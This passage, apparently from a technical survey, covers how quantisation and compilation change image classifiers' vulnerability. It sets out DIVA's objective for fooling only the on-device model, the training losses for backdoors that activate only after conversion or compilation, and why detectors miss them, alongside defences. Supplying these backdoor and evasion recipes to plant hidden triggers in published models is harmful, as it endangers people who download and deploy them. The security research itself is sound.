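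The way a model is quantised may matter more than the number of bits. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that PGD with a limit of about 8 levels left a full-precision model with 3 per cent accuracy and a model quantised after training with 8 per cent. A model made by quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding so that the model learns to tolerate it, kept 53 per cent accuracy. Gradient masking may account for part of that figure.

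Running a model in int8 seems to weaken some attacks much more than others. Huckelberry and colleagues describe their attack as specific to quantised hardware, but it did almost as much damage in full precision. They also cite tests by Costa and Pinto in which one version of the Square Attack, which searches at random using the model's confidence scores, cut accuracy by 82.2 points in full precision but only 5.2 in int8. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, cut accuracy by about 81 points in both, although it needed changes of about 20 levels in int8 and 3 in full precision. A tester who used only the Square Attack would therefore have thought the int8 model far safer than it was.

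### Patches

An adversarial patch is a small area that the attacker can fill with any colours, like a sticker on a sign. Guesmi and colleagues computed patches on full-precision models and tested them on quantised ones. They report success rates above 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 3.5 per cent of the picture, even when the models were quantised to 2 bits.

That holds for many of their models, but not all. Against the classifier VGG-16, the success rate of a patch made by the LAVAN method fell from 87 per cent at full precision to 77 per cent at the lowest precision, while that of a patch made by the GAP method fell from 96 to 49 per cent. On ImageNet, LAVAN's success rate fell from 96–100 per cent to 50–66 per cent at 2 bits. Ordinary conversion to 8 bits also made two vision transformers, a newer kind of image model, less vulnerable, reducing attack success from 84–94 per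 cent to 59–65 per cent.

Quantisation weakens patches, but they remain a threat. Guesmi and colleagues attribute this to the patches' high contrast. A patch can turn a black pixel white, so it can push the model's internal values so far past a boundary that a small shift in the boundary makes no difference. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels has a smaller margin, so the same shift is more likely to stop it.

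### Using poor transfer as a defence

If attacks transfer poorly between versions of a model, comparing the versions' predictions could help detect them. Bernhard and colleagues combined their full-precision CIFAR-10 network with its 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions and accepted a prediction only if at least four of the five networks agreed. Predictions were accepted for 87 per cent of clean pictures, and 90 per cent of those predictions were correct.

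The defence did not stop attacks computed on the full-precision network. Under the BIM attack, the system accepted a wrong answer for 56 per cent of the pictures. The 1-bit network alone gave a wrong answer for only 36 per cent, and it classified about as many clean pictures correctly as the whole group. Bernhard and colleagues concede that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model.

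### Fooling only the model on the device

A company may need thousands of converted versions of one model. Hao and colleagues report, for example, that Facebook's models run on more than 2,000 types of chip. Engineers therefore tend to check suspicious images with the original model, and if its output is correct, they may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Hao and colleagues designed an attack called DIVA to exploit this habit. It looks for a change, within the usual budget, that maximises

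p_original(y) − c · p_int8(y)

where y is the correct label and each p is the probability that one version of the model gives to it. The first term keeps the original's answer correct, while the second pushes the int8 version away from it. The constant c sets the balance and is normally 1. The attack follows the gradient of this difference in small steps, as PGD does for a single model.

In one example, the original model gave "pineapple" 100.0 per cent confidence for a photograph, and the int8 version gave it 98.5 per cent, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. After the attack, the original still gave "pineapple" 76.1 per cent, but the int8 version gave 79.2 per cent to "cairn", a pile of stones. That left at most 20.8 per cent for "pineapple", so the difference grew to at least 55.3 percentage points.

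The team compared DIVA with PGD on 3,000 photographs that every version of the model had classified correctly. Each attack had 20 steps of one level and could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels in total.

| Model | DIVA fools int8 (%) | PGD fools int8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| MobileNet | 95.1 | 98.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 96.7 | 98.4 |

DIVA was only 1.7 to 3.6 points weaker than PGD on the int8 models, but it was much better at fooling them while leaving the original's answer correct. It did so on 92.3 to 97 per cent of photographs, compared with 30.2 to 50.9 per cent for PGD. According to the paper's summary, DIVA is 1.9 to 4.2 times as likely to escape detection. The top of that range comes from a stricter measure, under which the int8 version's wrong answer must not be among the original's five most likely labels.

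The attacks so far assume that the attacker has both versions of the model. An attacker who owns a phone that runs the model may have only the int8 version, but can extract its weights, scales and zero points and use them to train a full-precision stand-in for the original. With this stand-in, DIVA fooled the int8 version but not the original on 71.1 to 96.2 per cent of photographs. With stand-ins for both versions, the rate was 30.3 to 77.2 per cent.

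The attack also worked on real integer arithmetic. The team converted a face-recognition model with TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) and tested it on the type of processor found in phones. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 99.4 and 99.0 per cent, yet DIVA succeeded on 98 per cent of the faces. Because the converted model provides no gradients, the team computed the attack on a floating-point simulation of it.

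Adversarial training made the original and int8 versions fail together more often. With an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD fooled only the int8 version on 10.5 per cent of images, and DIVA did so on about 21 per cent at its best setting. The training therefore made attacks easier to notice with the original model, but PGD still reduced the int8 version's accuracy to 23 per cent.

### Models built to change on conversion

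Someone who trains the model can create much larger differences than the ones DIVA looks for, which conversion creates by chance. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, or about 0.002 with the toy model's step of 0.00394. When a layer adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.04. If the trainer chooses the weights so that all the errors shift the total in the same direction, the shift can be almost 2.

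Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, used this to hide a backdoor. Their attacker publishes a full-precision model that passes its tests, and a customer downloads it and converts it. The trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of the picture. During training, the attacker minimises

loss(f(x), y) + λ · Σ [α · loss(f(x_t), y) + β · loss(Q(x_t), y_t)]

f is the full-precision model, Q is a quantised version of it, x is an ordinary picture with the correct label y, x_t is a picture with the trigger, and y_t is the label that the attacker wants. The first term trains the full-precision model on its normal task, the second trains it to ignore the trigger, and the third trains the quantised version to output y_t when the trigger is present. The sum covers several bit widths, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the customer will choose. The constants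 λ, α and β set the weight of each part.

The table shows how often CIFAR-10 models gave the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger. About 10 per cent would be normal, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to that class.

| Model | Full precision (%) | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 |
| ResNet18 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

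The backdoor worked in all three models at 4 bits but failed in VGG16 at 8 bits. This is consistent with the finer steps of 8-bit quantisation leaving less rounding error for the attacker to exploit. But on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, 8-bit quantisation raised the backdoor's success rate in VGG16 from 0.4 per cent in full precision to 99.4 per cent.

The same method can make conversion ruin a model. One ResNet18's accuracy fell from 93.2 per cent in full precision to 10.0 per cent at 8 bits, no better than guessing. Hong and colleagues also limited the damage to one class. In another ResNet18, 8-bit conversion reduced accuracy on the chosen class from 98.9 per cent to zero and left the other classes almost unchanged.

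### Attacks on standard conversion tools

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, showed that ordinary int8 conversion with TensorFlow Lite or PyTorch Mobile can also activate a backdoor that is dormant in the full-precision model. They found that training for both behaviours at once was unstable, so they trained the model in two stages. First they planted an ordinary backdoor, which works in both versions. Then they retrained the full-precision model to ignore the trigger while keeping the backdoor in the int8 version.

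This is possible because many full-precision weights round to the same integer. Weights of 10.8 and 11.2 quantisation steps both become 11, so an attacker can change a weight from one to the other without changing the converted model. The team tested three architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The trigger had no effect before conversion and worked almost every time afterwards.

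The TensorFlow Lite converter works as specified, and Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting it could not prevent the attack, because the weakness comes from converting a finished model to lower precision, whichever program does it.

### Changes made by a compiler

A model can change even if it keeps its floating-point numbers. A deep-learning compiler merges and reorders calculations when it translates a model into fast code for a particular chip. For example, it might replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, but rounding can make the results differ slightly.

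Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that the differences for three compilers were tiny, between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. On ordinary test images, the compiled models always gave the same label as the originals. The team then built models that turn these differences into a backdoor.

They split a model at its first activation layer, which in many models passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. They designed a trigger that makes the values before this layer unusually large, then looked for a threshold between the original model's value and the compiled model's. Suppose a triggered picture gives 5.000001 in the original and 5.000003 after compilation. If the attacker subtracts 5.000002 before the activation layer, the layer outputs zero in the original and a small positive number in the compiled model. The attacker then trains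 the rest of the model to give a chosen label whenever that output is positive.

Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors detected nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the answers to clean pictures stayed the same. These models' behaviour depends on how a machine does its arithmetic, as does that of the networks Szász and colleagues built to mislead verifiers. The attack also worked with compilers other than the one the attacker had used.

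Chen and colleagues also searched 100 popular models on Hugging Face for accidental cases and report "natural triggers" in 31. These are weaker than a planted backdoor, whose trigger works on almost any picture. The search starts from inputs for which the model's two most likely answers are almost tied, so even a tiny numerical difference can change the label.

### Can detectors find the backdoor after conversion?

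Scanning only the full-precision model will miss a backdoor that becomes active only after conversion, but the converted model is difficult to scan. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detectors on ordinary backdoors, which work both before and after conversion, in one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on traffic signs.

| Version | Successful detections, out of 10 | Backdoor success (%) |
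|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 2 | 99.8 and 99.4 |
| Int8 | 0 | 99.8 and 99.4 |
| Simulated 4-bit | 1 | 91.0 and 99.3 |

Four of the five detectors had already failed in full precision, so int8 conversion could have neutralised only Neural Cleanse, though the paper says it neutralised them all. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any picture, and it flags the model if one label needs an unusually small pattern. In full precision, the backdoor's label on CIFAR-10 needed a pattern of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In int8, the reported patterns all had a size of 27.9.

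Pandey and Ye attribute this to int8 rounding distorting the search. A simpler explanation is that the detector received no gradient from the model. The search also has a term that shrinks the pattern, and without a gradient to oppose it, that term would shrink every label's pattern alike. The 4-bit results support this explanation. If coarse rounding were the problem, detection should have been worse at 4 bits than at 8. But when Pandey and Ye simulated 4-bit weights in floating point, which keeps gradients available, the pattern sizes differed between labels and the detector still found the traffic-sign backdoor.

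The int8 test may also have converted very little of the model. The study used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation, which does not convert convolutional layers, and these make up nearly all of a ResNet-18. This would explain why accuracy on clean pictures stayed at exactly 90.8 and 96.0 per cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a detector can fail on an int8 model than that int8 arithmetic hides backdoors.

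Ma and colleagues also found that two of the four detectors they tried, ABS and MNTD, missed the backdoor even in the int8 model, where it was fully active.

A floating-point simulation of the converted model could solve the gradient problem, since it reproduces the rounding but still lets a detector compute approximate gradients. Attackers already use such simulations. Hao and colleagues computed DIVA on one, and Ma and colleagues built one to speed up their training, cutting one pass through the data from more than 83 hours to about two minutes. A detector's simulation would have to match the device's arithmetic closely, and for the compiler attack, even adding numbers in a different order could hide the backdoor.

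### What checking the converted model can catch

Measuring the converted model's accuracy is easy and exposes the crudest attacks, such as one that cuts a ResNet18's accuracy from 93.2 to 10.0 per cent. Measuring accuracy for each class would expose the version that ruins only one class. Neither test reveals a backdoor, because ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger. Hong and colleagues' backdoored ResNet18 scored 93.3 per cent on clean pictures in full precision and 91.4 per cent at 8 bits, a loss that an engineer might easily attribute to rounding.

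Running the original and 8-bit models on the same picture is a good way to catch DIVA, which succeeds only if they disagree. Comparing their labels would also flag many clean photographs, since conversion changed whether the answer was right for 6 to 8 per cent of them. Comparing confidence should produce fewer false alarms. The two models' confidence in the correct label differed by 7.9 points on average for clean photographs and by 56.6 to 72.4 for DIVA's images. But a phone may not have room for the original model, in which case it would have to send pictures to a server. The comparison also misses any attack that fools both models, as PGD often does.

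Comparing the original and converted models can expose a backdoor that only conversion activates, but only when a picture contains the trigger. To find the backdoor earlier, engineers have to search for the trigger, with the difficulties described above. Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before conversion, which makes sense for ordinary backdoors but would miss a dormant one. They also recommend watching for unexpected changes in the model's answers after conversion.

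A customer can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Hong and colleagues briefly retrained all the layers of a backdoored ResNet18 on a small part of the training data before converting it. This cut the backdoor's success rate at 8 bits from about 99 per cent to 11 per cent, which is close to chance. Retraining only the last layer, as developers often do to adapt a model to a new task, did not remove the backdoor.

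Adding random noise to the weights takes less work, but the evidence conflicts. Ma and colleagues recommend it as an easy defence. In Hong and colleagues' tests, noise about as large as the rounding errors left the backdoor working 97.8 per cent of the time at 8 bits. Their attack trained the model for several bit widths at once, which may have made the backdoor robust to small changes in the weights. A customer who doesn't know how the attacker trained the model can't rely on noise.

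Full retraining is the better-supported remedy, but it takes data and computing power, and many people download finished models because they lack both. Hong and colleagues point out that a customer with these resources could train a low-precision model from scratch and would not need the supplier's model.
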